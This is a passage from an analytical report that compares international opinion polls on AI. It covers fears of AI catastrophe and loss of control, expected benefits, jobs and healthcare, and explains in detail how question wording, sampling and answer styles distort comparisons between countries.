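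If the order is right, Chinese adults were more likely than Germans to put existential risk first, so the idea is not foreign to them, which is a useful corrective to the student survey. But a ranking shows only how one fear compares with another. Even someone who is barely worried about AI has to put something first, and people who are terrified of extinction may still rank losing their job above it. India's low position could mean that Indians fear catastrophe less than Americans do, or that they fear it just as much but fear unemployment more.

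### India and other emerging economies

Other surveys suggest that concern in India is high. One of the oldest questions comes from the polling company Ipsos, which asked 24,471 adults in 34 countries for their predictions about 2023. The World Economic Forum's *Here's which countries are fearful of AI* (2023) reports that an average of 27%, almost the same as the year before, thought a rogue AI program was likely to cause problems around the world that year. The figure was much higher in India, Indonesia and China.

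The question covered a single year, and "problems" could mean anything from a crashed website to a war. Still, China was near the top, despite its low position in GlobeScan's survey of young people. The difference could come from the question, since people may expect something to go wrong without considering it very serious, or from age or the years between the two surveys. Whatever the reason, it would be a mistake to describe the Chinese public as simply unafraid of AI.

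GlobeScan's survey has the best coverage of emerging economies. The table shows the percentage of Generation Z respondents in each market who called the dangers of AI "very serious".

| Share answering "very serious" | Emerging economies | Advanced economies |
|---|---|---|
| 34% to 40% | India 40, Indonesia 39, South Africa 39, Kenya 34 | United States 40, Australia 34 |
| 25% to 33% | Mexico 33, Argentina 30, Saudi Arabia 30, Colombia 29, Nigeria 28, Peru 28, Turkey 27, Egypt 25 | Poland 31, Singapore 30, United Kingdom 30, Canada 27 |
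| 19% to 24% | Brazil 23, Morocco 20, Vietnam 19 | Germany 24, South Korea 21, Portugal 20, Spain 20, Hong Kong 19 |
| 12% to 18% | China 13, Thailand 12 | France 18, Sweden 18, Netherlands 16, Italy 13, Japan 12 |

The average share of young people who saw a very serious danger was 28% across the 17 emerging economies and 23% across the 16 advanced ones. Young people in poorer countries were therefore at least as likely to see one, even though people there are usually more optimistic about AI. India and the United States are tied at the top, although Indians are far more hopeful. Indian concern may also be growing. According to Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, the share of Indians who felt nervous about AI rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, the sharpest increase among the countries it tracked.

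Public First's June 2026 survey covered 15 countries, with an average of about 1,200 respondents in each. Many respondents described a fear of AI that "takes control". Seven of the countries were emerging economies: Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam. The survey did not include China, as Chen (2026) points out in *China's AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows*.

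GZERO Media reports that Nigerians were the most likely to expect AI to make society better on balance, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. Americans and Canadians were the most negative. More than 90% of all respondents believed that AI had transformed the world or would transform it, so the optimism doesn't come from thinking that AI is unimportant.

The published accounts give only combined results on the fear of AI taking control for the 15 countries, eight of which are advanced economies. They therefore don't show whether the fear is as common in Nigeria as in Canada.

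The survey's question about a pause is a little more informative. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China’s AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* quotes Public First as finding that most people in "nearly every country" clearly supported pausing the development of AI. Unless there were many exceptions, most of the seven emerging economies must have had such a majority, probably including some of the most optimistic. But people might want a pause to protect their jobs, so this doesn't show that they fear losing control of AI.

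### People who are offline

An online survey can be badly wrong about a country where many people are offline. Suppose 40% of a country's adults are offline and 60% of those online say they fear an AI catastrophe. The online group contributes 36 points to the national figure (60% of 60%), and the offline group could add anything from 0 to 40, so the true share could be anywhere from 36% to 76%. A larger online sample would not narrow that range, and weighting would help only if people online and offline had similar views on AI.

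Surveys in India can give very different impressions of how familiar people are with AI. Pew Research Center interviewed Indians face to face in 2025 and found that only 14% had heard a lot about AI. Stanford HAI reports that, in the same year, more than 80% of employees in India said they used AI at work at least semi-regularly. The questions and populations differ, since many Indian adults are not employees, but the results are hard to reconcile unless the second survey mostly reached well-connected workers. Such a survey would probably also overstate how familiar Indians are with arguments about AI catastrophe.

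It is unclear whether surveying everyone would raise or lower the reported level of fear. People who have heard little about AI may have no opinion, or they may know it mainly from films in which machines attack humanity. Face-to-face interviews can reach them, but if only 14% of Indians have heard a lot about AI, many answers to a question about extinction would be first reactions rather than settled views.

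International averages can also misrepresent world opinion. Ipsos described the respondents in a 28-country survey from late 2023 as "online adults under age 75" and did not adjust its average for population, so a country of six million counts as much as India.

### Countries with almost no data

Russia is the largest gap in polling of the major powers. It was not in Pew's 2025 survey, GlobeScan's or Public First's. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026), a study for the communications firm CARMA, included 300 Russians, but a sample that small would have a margin of error of almost 6 points even if it were randomly selected. CARMA also gives a total of 6,300 respondents in 19 countries, while the national figures add up to 6,000. The study was written for public relations staff, and the main reasons it gives for distrust of AI are cybercrime, misinformation and job losses. It is a poor basis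 for any claim about whether Russians fear losing control of AI.

Slightly more evidence exists for the Gulf states. GlobeScan's figure was 30% for both young Saudis and young Britons. Melbourne Business School found that people in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates trusted AI more than people in advanced economies did, and were more likely to think existing safeguards adequate. People who are satisfied with safeguards might fear catastrophe less, but most were probably thinking of the AI they use now. Both countries are investing heavily in data centres, so a treaty limiting computing power would need their cooperation.

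The Pew, GlobeScan and Public First surveys also all left out Pakistan, Bangladesh and Ethiopia, which together have more than 500 million people. Coverage of other questions about AI is improving. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports Gallup's findings on optimism and concern in 37 countries, and *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports Pew's findings on jobs and inequality, also in 37. Polling organisations can clearly reach people in dozens of countries, so data on catastrophe is scarce partly because of which questions they choose to ask.

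## How much do the answers depend on the question?

In three polls taken within about a month of one another in the autumn of 2026, the share of Americans who feared that AI could end humanity was 33%, 63% and 73%. Because the polls were so close together, most of the difference must come from how the pollsters asked and whom they reached. If answers within one country can vary by 40 points, we should be careful about comparing countries whose people answered different questions. The United States and Britain are good places to study the problem because pollsters there have tried many wordings.

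### Five American polls

The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 73% were very or somewhat concerned about a threat to human survival. In Public First's poll for Politico, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. In ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 33% saw a "high risk" of extinction.

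Two other polls asked about less extreme concerns. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) covers a poll about the pace of AI development and about human control, conducted by AP-NORC, a research centre linked to the Associated Press.

| Poll | Question | Answers | Source |
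|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, published 30 September | "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so concerned 14%, not at all 11% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Public First for Politico, 13–15 September | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26%, very small or none 22% | The Express Tribune |
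| Ipsos for ABC News and the Washington Post, 9–13 October | How great is the risk of human extinction from the growth of AI? | High risk 33% | ABC News |
| CBS News, published 18 September | Worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | A majority worried | CBS News |
| AP-NORC, published 8 October | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or about right? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% | Fortune |
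| Same AP-NORC poll | How important is it for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control? | "Extremely" or "very" important: about 80% | Fortune |

The three figures on human survival are much closer if we count only the strongest answers. Quinnipiac found that 38% were very concerned, Public First that 37% thought the risk was significant or almost certain, and Ipsos that 33% thought it was high. The headline figures differ mainly because Quinnipiac's 73% and Public First's 63% include people who gave milder answers. The match could be partly luck, since the wordings and samples differ, but it suggests that a little over a third of Americans took the danger very seriously that autumn.

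Reporting answers on a scale as a single percentage requires choosing a cutoff, and people often choose it after seeing the answers. Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, reported a figure of 78% from the same Public First poll by including even people who saw only a small risk. Comparisons between countries should use the same cutoff everywhere and preferably show results for several cutoffs.

The wording before the scale matters too. Something can "potentially threaten" human survival and still be very unlikely to end it, so respondents can easily express some concern when answering Quinnipiac's question. The question also doesn't specify whether people or AI would do the harm. In the same poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents, so the 73% can't be treated as a measure of fear of losing control of AI.

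Some of that concern may be unease about AI in general. Six months earlier, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 80% of Americans were concerned about AI, and 38% very concerned, in response to a question that didn't mention survival. In September, 38% were also very concerned about human survival. That month's warnings may have raised the September figure, but it would be odd for the two shares to match exactly if people were carefully separating extinction from AI as a whole.

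### Middle answers and definitions

General attitudes to AI vary just as much with the question. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys from March to October 2026, all with probability samples. Only 9% of people were positive about AI in the Pew and Gallup surveys, compared with 34% in Quinnipiac's and 42% in Ipsos's. In the fifth survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 17% expected AI to have a positive impact on the country.

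Much of the difference between surveys comes from whether people can give a middle answer. Pew Research Center (2026) let people say they were "equally concerned and excited", and 37% did. In the Ipsos poll, 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good, which left almost nobody in between. Roser found more negative than positive answers in all five surveys, though the share of positive answers varied.

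How a poll describes AI can also affect the answers. In early 2023, Monmouth University described AI as computers that can "think for themselves", and 9% of Americans expected it to do more good than harm. When Rethink Priorities asked a similar question that April, 48% did. Monmouth's description may have made people imagine something hostile, but the two samples probably differed too. Even when the two pollsters asked, in nearly the same words, whether a federal agency should regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, Monmouth found 55% in favour and Rethink Priorities 70%.

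People also give gloomier answers about society than about themselves. *Public Attitudes on AI* (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2026) found that 40% of Americans thought generative AI very or extremely risky for society, but only 23% thought it that risky for themselves. YouGov (2026) found a similar gap, with 46% expecting a bad effect on society and 28% on their own lives. Questions about extinction are about everyone, so people probably answer them from their gloomier view of society.

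### Agreeing with statements

Many questions about AI risk, including the one based on the extinction statement, ask whether people agree with a statement. Some people tend to agree with a statement regardless of its content, out of politeness or because agreeing takes less effort than finding an objection. Survey researchers call this acquiescence.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) suggests how much the format of a question could matter. In June 2026 the institute surveyed 1,007 likely American voters from online panels. Between 82% and 86% agreed with three statements about keeping AI under control. Between 59% and 71% were in favour when asked whether they supported or opposed a single proposal, and 62% to 78% chose the stricter approach when given a stricter and a looser one. Because the proposals also differed, the survey can't isolate the effect of format. An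 off-switch, for example, may be more popular than a government safety review.

In that survey, support for nearly the same policy varied with the alternatives offered. When no alternative was offered, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. But when the choice was between mandatory safety standards and a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, only 21% chose the ban. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban. Agreeing with the first question was an easy way to express concern. Acquiescence probably added to the 82%, but the lack of an alternative may have mattered more.

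Wording doesn't always make much difference. In 2023, YouGov tested three wordings of a question about a six-month pause in some AI development, one of which included an argument against the pause. Support was between 58% and 61% for all three. Rethink Priorities gave somewhat more space to the opposing view and still found 51% in favour and 25% against. One-sided wording therefore doesn't fully explain the support for a pause in 2023.

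### Rating and ranking

In YouGov's 2023 poll, which asked people to rate each of several causes separately, 44% of Americans thought extinction from AI likely. When YouGov (2025) let people pick up to three likely causes from a list, 16% picked robots or AI. In the Rethink Priorities poll of April 2023, people could choose only one cause, and 4% chose AI. These figures are compatible because people's picks depend on what else is on the list.

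People can also give high ratings without much thought. In YouGov's 2023 survey, 25% of Americans rated an alien invasion at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, and one in ten were concerned about all nine causes listed. In 2025, when respondents could name at most three causes, only 2% picked an alien invasion. The 44% who rated AI likely in 2023 were still well above the share for aliens, so their answers can't all be careless, but the alien result suggests that some people mean very little by "somewhat likely".

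A time limit also lowers the share of people who say extinction is likely. Rethink Priorities found that 9% of Americans thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. YouGov's question in the same month set no limit, so respondents could have been thinking of the distant future.

The same Rethink Priorities poll found that 72% of Americans worried only a little or not at all about AI in their daily lives, although 51% supported a pause. Three years later, The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) found a similar contrast among 3,008 registered voters, of whom 27% thought extinction from AI likely but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. The headline is a little unfair, since someone may care about extinction and still put the cost of living and healthcare first.

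### Prompted and unprompted answers in Britain

The best British evidence on wording comes from comparing questions that list possible answers with questions that let people write their own. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. About 9% mentioned AI. Climate change came first with 58%, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction with 42% and pandemics with 37%. A quarter mentioned asteroids or other cosmic events.

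When YouGov gave Britons a list to choose from in 2023, about 17% chose AI, eight points more than in the Rethink Priorities study, which didn't use a list. The list's effect may be larger than that gap, because nearly everyone in the Rethink Priorities study named three causes, while YouGov's respondents chose about two on average. Most threats therefore scored higher without a list (climate change got 38% in YouGov's poll), but AI scored lower.

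Rethink Priorities suggests two explanations. People may not think of AI until someone mentions it, but then find the danger plausible. Or they may think of it but not mention it for fear of looking silly, a fear that goes away when they see AI on a pollster's list. To check for such reticence, the organisation had asked people in its American poll to guess how many others believed that extinction from AI within 10 years was at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18%, twice the 9% who said they believed it themselves. Some people may have hidden their view, but people may also just overestimate how worried others are.

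Unprompted questions miss dangers that people take seriously but don't recall at that moment. They are better at measuring what is on people's minds. In YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*, from the week of the 2023 AI Safety Summit, 18% of Britons said they thought first of risks to humanity's survival when AI came up, while half thought first of everyday matters such as jobs.

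### Opinions formed on the spot

Many people have never considered the questions that pollsters ask about AI, so they base their answers on whatever comes to mind, such as a recent headline or the wording of the question. In YouGov (2025), 40% of Americans said they did not understand the issues surrounding AI very much, or at all.

Opinions of this kind change easily with the alternatives offered. The AI Policy Institute asked voters whether to ban local data centres or allow them without any rules specific to AI, and 57% chose the ban. When the other option was to allow data centres with safety rules, only 38% chose the ban, although the ban was worded the same way.

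A "not sure" option reveals some of this uncertainty. When YouGov (2026) asked whether the federal government should block states from passing their own AI laws, 31% said yes and 30% were not sure. When the AI Policy Institute offered three possible arrangements instead, only 16% chose to bar states from regulating AI, and 14% were unsure. If a poll has no "not sure" option, the guesses of unsure respondents are counted as support or opposition.

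### Trends

Repeating a question word for word avoids most of these problems because its flaws stay roughly the same each time. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) found that 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. The figure was 43% when YouGov repeated the question in November, and the marketing publication MarketingProfs reports that it had fallen to 36% by late 2024.

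By September 2026 concern had risen again, though not among everyone. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned had grown from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives had gone from 45% to 44%.

The share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, and was still 52% in June 2026. Anyone who used Pew's question to measure fear of extinction would have missed the decline that YouGov found between 2023 and 2024.

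Britons have also become more worried about AI, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published in September 2026 after a week of public warnings. Their worries include jobs and much else, so we can't infer from the rise how many more Britons fear extinction.

### How countries can look falsely alike or different

Asking the same question everywhere does not guarantee a fair comparison, because people in different countries can use the same answers differently. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, is more common in some cultures than in others. Suppose that 5% of people in one country and 20% in another agree with any statement, and that 40% of everyone else in each country sincerely agrees with the one in the poll. The poll will show 43% agreement in the first country and 52% in the second.

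Acquiescence can also hide a real difference. If sincere agreement were 50% in the first country and 40% in the second, surveys would show about 52% in both. Even when acquiescence is equally common everywhere, it shrinks the gaps between countries. If a fifth of people in every country agree with any statement, a real gap of 20 points will appear as 16. Acquiescence could have created part of the 16-point spread in agreement with the extinction statement in 2023, or hidden a larger one.

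People also differ in how readily they choose the ends of a scale. If 60% of people are concerned in each of two countries, but half of them answer "very concerned" in one and a fifth in the other, the share who are "very concerned" will be 30% in the first and 12% in the second. Researchers have often found that people in Japan and China choose the ends of scales less than Americans do. The 27-point gap that GlobeScan found between young Americans and young Chinese in calling AI's dangers "very serious" is probably too large to be only a difference in answering style, but the actual difference in concern may well be smaller.

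Translation can create differences too. The English word "concerned" can mean anything from mildly uneasy to afraid. A French translator has to choose between "préoccupé" and the more anxious "inquiet", and the choice might change the results. A second person who translates the question back into English will catch a gross mistake but often miss a difference in strength.

Test interviews with a few people can catch some of these problems before the main survey, as Gallup's did. Lau and Nugroho report that one draft question, on whether AI made people more hopeful or more worried about the future, drew the most thoughtful responses but did not fit what people felt. One Indian woman said she was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". Others felt differently when thinking about themselves than about other people, or about AI now than about AI in the future.

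Gallup replaced the either/or choice with separate yes/no questions about feelings such as happiness, sadness and worry. This lets people express mixed feelings, but it also gives people who tend to say yes more chances to do so. If many people in one country say that AI makes them both happy and sad, Gallup will have to work out whether they have mixed feelings or just tend to say yes.

Unequal awareness is harder to fix. Gallup asks its attitude questions only of people who have heard of AI. If 60% of them are worried in each of two countries, the countries will look identical. But if 95% of adults have heard of AI in one country and 50% in the other, worried people who have heard of AI make up 57% of all adults in the first and 30% in the second. Both comparisons are legitimate, but one describes people who have heard of AI and the other describes all adults. Lau and Nugroho found that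 many people who had never used AI gave reasoned answers about it, so leaving out non-users would have discarded real opinions.

Experience with AI may also affect how worried people are. In 2023 YouGov found that 63% of Americans who used AI tools fairly often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. If the same pattern held elsewhere, a country with more AI users would appear more worried than another, even if users in the two countries thought alike. But the pattern may not hold elsewhere, and the American users may have been more concerned for other reasons, such as age or interest in the news.

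Finally, the organisations that pay for surveys choose what to ask. All three statements in the AI Policy Institute's survey favoured more control over AI, and none suggested, for example, that fear of AI is exaggerated. The institute did publish its full wording and pair most of its policy options with objections. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which called for a pause in 2023, found that just under two-thirds of Americans supported an immediate pause until AI is proven safe. An AI company could just as easily ask only about medical advances. If campaigners pay for polling in one country and industry pays for it in another, the effect of having different sponsors could be mistaken for a difference in public opinion.

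### What a better question would need

A good question for comparing countries would name one outcome and one period, such as "How likely is it that AI will cause the deaths of most people on Earth within the next 50 years?" Pollsters would need to ask separately about loss of control and about how worried people are. Answer options such as "less than 1 in 100" or "more than 1 in 2" would translate better than "moderate", although pollsters would have to check that people who rarely use probabilities understand them.

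Respondents should rate other dangers on the same scale, including nuclear war, a pandemic and something far-fetched, like the alien invasion in YouGov's polling. If people in one country rate everything as likely, their high figure for AI is weak evidence that AI in particular worries them. The difference between their answers on AI and on nuclear war is more informative, because a habit of choosing high answers raises both.

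When a pollster does use a statement, a random half of the sample should see its opposite instead. In the earlier example, with 40% sincere agreement and 20% who agree with anything, 52% would agree with the statement and 68% with its opposite. These add up to 120%, and the 20 points above 100% are the share of people who agree with anything, if everyone else takes a side.

The survey would have to use probability samples and the same interview method in every country, within the same few weeks. It should offer "don't know" everywhere and report each answer as a share of all adults. The definition of AI needs particular care. Gallup defines AI by its familiar uses, which works well for questions about everyday life. But a question about human extinction may seem absurd to people who have just heard AI described as a tool for writing emails, and obvious to people who have heard about machines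 that think for themselves. A pollster could test both descriptions on random halves of the sample in each country before relying on either.

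## How far do countries differ on AI's benefits?

People in different countries disagree widely about how much good AI will do. In YouGov's August 2025 survey of nine Western countries, between 25% and 28% of people in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States expected more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 42% in Denmark and 49% in Spain. Surveys that include Asia, Africa and Latin America find wider gaps, and usually more optimism in those regions than in North America and Europe. But there are many exceptions, and a country's wealth alone is a poor predictor of public opinion.

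People who don't expect AI to bring more benefits than drawbacks aren't always hostile to it. In the four English-speaking countries, 31% to 36% of people expected more drawbacks than benefits, and more than a third either expected neither to outweigh the other or had no opinion. In the other five countries, only 14% to 27% expected more drawbacks.

### Concern and excitement

In early 2025, Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. About half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were mainly concerned. The lowest shares were 16% in South Korea and 19% in India, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). South Korea is much richer than Brazil but much less concerned, so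 concern doesn't simply rise with national wealth.

"Equally concerned and excited" was the most common answer in 15 of those 25 countries, and mainly excited people were not the largest group in any of them. The median share across the countries was 42% for equally concerned and excited, 34% for mainly concerned and 16% for mainly excited.

Pew's next survey, from September 2026, covered 37 countries. According to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026), the median share of people who were mainly concerned was 37%, three points higher than in 2025. This is weak evidence of change because the 2026 survey covered more countries. But Lippert reports growing concern "in some places", and South Korea may be one of them. In 2025, 16% of South Koreans were mainly concerned. More were probably mainly excited, because 39% of those who had heard a lot about AI were,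 as were 19% of those who had heard a little. In 2026, Israel was the only country where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned.

Gallup's results came out five days after Pew's and look almost opposite. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings outnumbered negative ones in 34 of Gallup's 37 countries. The exceptions were the United States, Egypt and Palestine, according to *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026).

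The two surveys covered partly different countries, but the differences in their questions probably affect the results more. Pew asks people to weigh excitement against concern about AI's increased use, and someone who likes today's AI may still be uneasy about having more of it. Gallup asks about several feelings separately, and only asks people who have heard of AI. Either survey alone is weak evidence that the world is hopeful or worried. Comparing countries within the same survey is more informative, and Americans are near the worried end of both.

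Gallup also found that in 25 countries, most people who had heard of AI thought it would improve their daily lives, but most expected it to be good for their country in only 18. Some of these majorities would disappear if the percentages were of all adults. In a country where 81% had heard of AI, which was the median, 51% of that group is only about 41% of all adults. Microsoft, which sells AI, is Gallup's partner in the study.

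Ipsos asks people separately whether products and services that use AI make them excited and whether they make them nervous. Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026) reports that, on average across 32 countries, 51% were excited and 50% nervous, compared with 29% and 62% in Britain. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* reports that many people feel both, and that people in Asia and Latin America are more likely to be excited and to think AI has more benefits than drawbacks.

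Britain is moving away from the international average on these measures. British excitement about AI fell by eight points between 2025 and 2026, while the international average barely moved from the 52% in Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, which covered 30 countries. Britain therefore went from 15 points below average to 22. The share of Britons who saw more benefits than drawbacks also fell, from 46% in 2023 to 38% in 2026, whereas Stanford HAI reports that the international figure rose from 55% to 59% between 2024 and 2025. Ipsos suggests that AI may not be living up to the hype in Britain, where only 35% feel it has profoundly changed their daily lives in recent years. If so, some of the decline reflects disappointment with AI rather than fear of it.

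### Hopeful countries that are also cautious

The usual pattern is clearest in Public First's June 2026 survey, in which Nigeria, Vietnam, India and Brazil were the most hopeful about AI's effect on society and the United States and Canada the most negative. GZERO Media (2026) adds that France, the United Kingdom and Germany were the next most negative. (Public First has no connection with Public First Action, a political group that Anthropic backs.)

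Brazil was thus among the most hopeful countries in this survey and among the most concerned in Pew's a year earlier. Opinion may have changed, or the two surveys may have reached different people. Many Brazilians may also expect AI to do more good than harm and still be uneasy about it.

Some countries that are optimistic about AI are also cautious about it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes Southeast Asian countries as consistently the most optimistic. But in YouGov's *AI's rise sparks more caution than optimism across 17 markets*, Indonesians were the most likely to say they felt "cautious" about AI's growing role over the next decade, at 34%, compared with 22% overall. Spain was also among the more cautious countries, at 26%, although it was the most hopeful of the nine Western countries about AI's benefits.

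### Jobs and healthcare

Job losses are among the most widely shared everyday worries about AI. In nearly every country in Pew's 2026 survey, more people expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their country over the next 20 years than expected it to create more. Across countries, a median of 46% expected fewer jobs, 9% expected more, 13% expected little difference and 25% were not sure.

The share of people expecting fewer jobs varied widely. It was 76% in South Korea and Australia and 71% in the United States. Nigerians were evenly divided, with 26% expecting fewer jobs and 27% expecting more. In Thailand and the Philippines, many people were not sure. South Koreans were the least concerned in Pew's 2025 survey, so people can apparently expect a technology to eliminate jobs without being very worried about it.

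Some of the gap between richer and poorer countries comes from uncertainty. In many middle-income countries, wealthier and better-educated people were more likely to expect job losses, largely because poorer and less-educated people were more often unsure. People who had heard a lot about AI were also more likely to expect losses. As more people in these countries form an opinion, pessimism there could grow and narrow the gap. But Pew had asked the question before only in the United States, where the share expecting fewer jobs rose by seven points in two years, so it has no trend data to test this in middle-income countries.

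People are much more pessimistic about employment overall than about their own jobs. In the nine Western countries YouGov surveyed, between 45% and 66% of respondents expected AI to destroy more jobs than it created, but 67% to 80% of workers were not worried about its effect on their current job.

Healthcare is the best example of a benefit of AI that people in many countries recognise. YouGov asked people in nine countries whether AI had so far had a good or bad effect in each of 17 areas. Healthcare's net score (the percentage who saw a good effect minus the percentage who saw a bad one) was between +21 and +50 in every country. In the British government's 2023 survey, which included Japan, Singapore and South Korea, diagnosing illness was also among the uses people valued most, so the agreement may extend beyond the West. Any rule that people thought would slow medical AI would probably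 be unpopular in all of these countries.

Convenience in daily life and at work also scored positively everywhere, as did transport and fighting crime, though Germans were far more positive about transport and crime than anyone else. AI's effects on democracy and the news media scored negatively in all nine countries. Countries disagreed most about job security, which scored −56 in Britain but +6 in Italy and +10 in Spain. Many Italians and Spaniards evidently expect AI to destroy jobs later but don't think it has done so yet.

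The table shows how much the gap between countries depends on the question and which countries are included. Net scores have separate rows because they exaggerate differences. If one person in a hundred switches from "good" to "bad", the net score falls by two points.

| Survey | Question | Highest | Lowest | Gap in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, early 2025, 25 countries | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | About 50% (US, Italy and others) | 16% (South Korea) | About 34 | Pew Research Center; Axios |
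| Pew, 2026, 37 countries | AI will lead to fewer jobs | 76% (South Korea, Australia) | 26% or less (Nigeria 26%) | At least 50 | TechSpot |
| YouGov, August 2025, nine countries | AI will bring more benefits than drawbacks | 49% (Spain) | 25% (an English-speaking country) | 24 | YouGov |
| Same YouGov survey | AI will destroy more jobs than it creates | 66% (Britain, Australia) | 45% | 21 | YouGov |
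| Same YouGov survey, net scores | AI's effect on healthcare so far | +50 | +21 | 29 | YouGov |
| Same YouGov survey, net scores | AI's effect on job security so far | +10 (Spain) | −56 (Britain) | 66 | YouGov |

### Why are some publics more hopeful?

Expectations of economic growth are a common explanation for the differences between countries. Ipsos found in 2025 that excitement about AI "seems tied to economic outlooks", and GZERO Media links optimism in developing countries to hopes for growth and opportunity. People in those countries may also have less to lose, since AI threatens office jobs, which are more common in rich countries. If this explanation is right, governments there would have good reason to resist a broad treaty that slowed their access to AI. But the evidence is partly circular, because someone who is excited about AI for any reason will probably also expect it to help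 the economy.

Familiarity with AI does not explain the pattern well. Gallup found that frequent users tended to trust AI more and worry less, yet people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to worry more. Gallup calls this the "Paradox of the Worried West", but the two findings are compatible. Suppose that 60% of people in a rich country use AI daily, and that 40% of these users and 60% of everyone else worry about it. In a poorer country, 20% use it daily, and 10% of these users and 30% of everyone else worry. Daily users worry less than everyone else in both countries, but 48% of people worry in the rich country and only 26% in the poorer one. Something other than use must explain that difference. Pablo Diego-Rosell of Gallup told Gault that even among individuals, the survey can't show whether using AI reduces worry or whether calmer people use it more.

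Age probably explains a little of the difference between countries. In most countries in Pew's 2025 survey, people aged 50 and over were more likely to be mainly concerned than people under 35, and poorer countries tend to have younger populations. The gap was particularly wide in Greece, where 59% of the older group and 18% of the younger group were mainly concerned. Even there, moving 20 of every 100 adults from the older group to the younger one would lower the national figure by only about eight points. The age gap in the US is much smaller, so a younger population would barely change the US figure. On jobs, the pattern is reversed in a number of countries, where people under 35 are the age group most worried about losing work to AI.

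Age also can't explain why English-speaking countries are more negative than Western European ones. YouGov found that 40% to 49% of people aged 18 to 29 in the English-speaking countries worried about AI's effect on their future careers, compared with 23% to 38% in the Western European countries.

Trust in government may matter too. Pew Research Center found in 2025 that people who were enthusiastic about AI were more likely to trust their own country to regulate it, and Southeast Asian publics tend to be both hopeful and trusting. Greeks, about half of whom were mainly concerned about AI, had very little trust in their government to regulate it. But enthusiasm could just as easily lead to trust, because people who see little danger in AI don't need much from a regulator.

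Diego-Rosell calls worry about AI "a uniquely Western phenomenon" and lists the Netherlands, Canada, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta among the most worried countries. English is an official or main language in all of them except the Netherlands, and Gallup did not yet have results for Germany or France, so "English-speaking" might describe the pattern better than "Western". YouGov's results also suggest this, since Danes and Spaniards are Western too but much more hopeful than Britons.

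One possible reason is that English-speaking countries share a lot of news and online discussion. Gault suggests that months of warnings from AI company insiders may have affected Americans. Those warnings can't have created the difference, because Americans were already among the most worried in 2025, but earlier coverage could have contributed. Nigeria and India don't fit this explanation, since they have large English-language media but hopeful publics. Nor do Italy and Greece, where people were as concerned as Americans in Pew's 2025 survey. A proper test would require a survey that also asked people which news they follow.

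General unhappiness could be another cause. Diego-Rosell suggests that in the countries where negative feelings outnumbered positive ones, people who were already worried or stressed may have answered more negatively about AI. That seems plausible for Palestine, but Gallup's data can't separate feelings about AI from feelings about everything else.

Finally, some of the pattern may come from which people the surveys reach. In many countries, Pew found more concern among people who are online less often. In Greece, 52% of them were mainly concerned, compared with 20% of people who are online almost constantly. An online panel in such a country could easily make the public look less worried than it is, which might explain why Italians seem more worried in Pew's survey than in YouGov's. The same bias could exaggerate optimism in poorer countries, where more people are offline.

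It can't be the whole explanation, because Pew interviewed Indians face to face and still found that only 19% were mainly concerned. But in several countries, people who were online less often or had heard less about AI were less likely to answer the question. Where many people have barely heard of AI, the share who say they are concerned may be low partly because many have no opinion yet.

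## Do countries agree more about catastrophe than about benefits?

There is only weak evidence that countries agree more about AI catastrophe than about AI's benefits. In YouGov's survey of nine Western countries, answers differed less between countries on human extinction from AI than on AI's benefits, but mostly because few people in any country chose AI as a likely cause of extinction. In Public First's later poll of six countries for Politico, countries differed as much about the danger of extinction as about whether to build more powerful AI.

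### Why both questions must come from one survey

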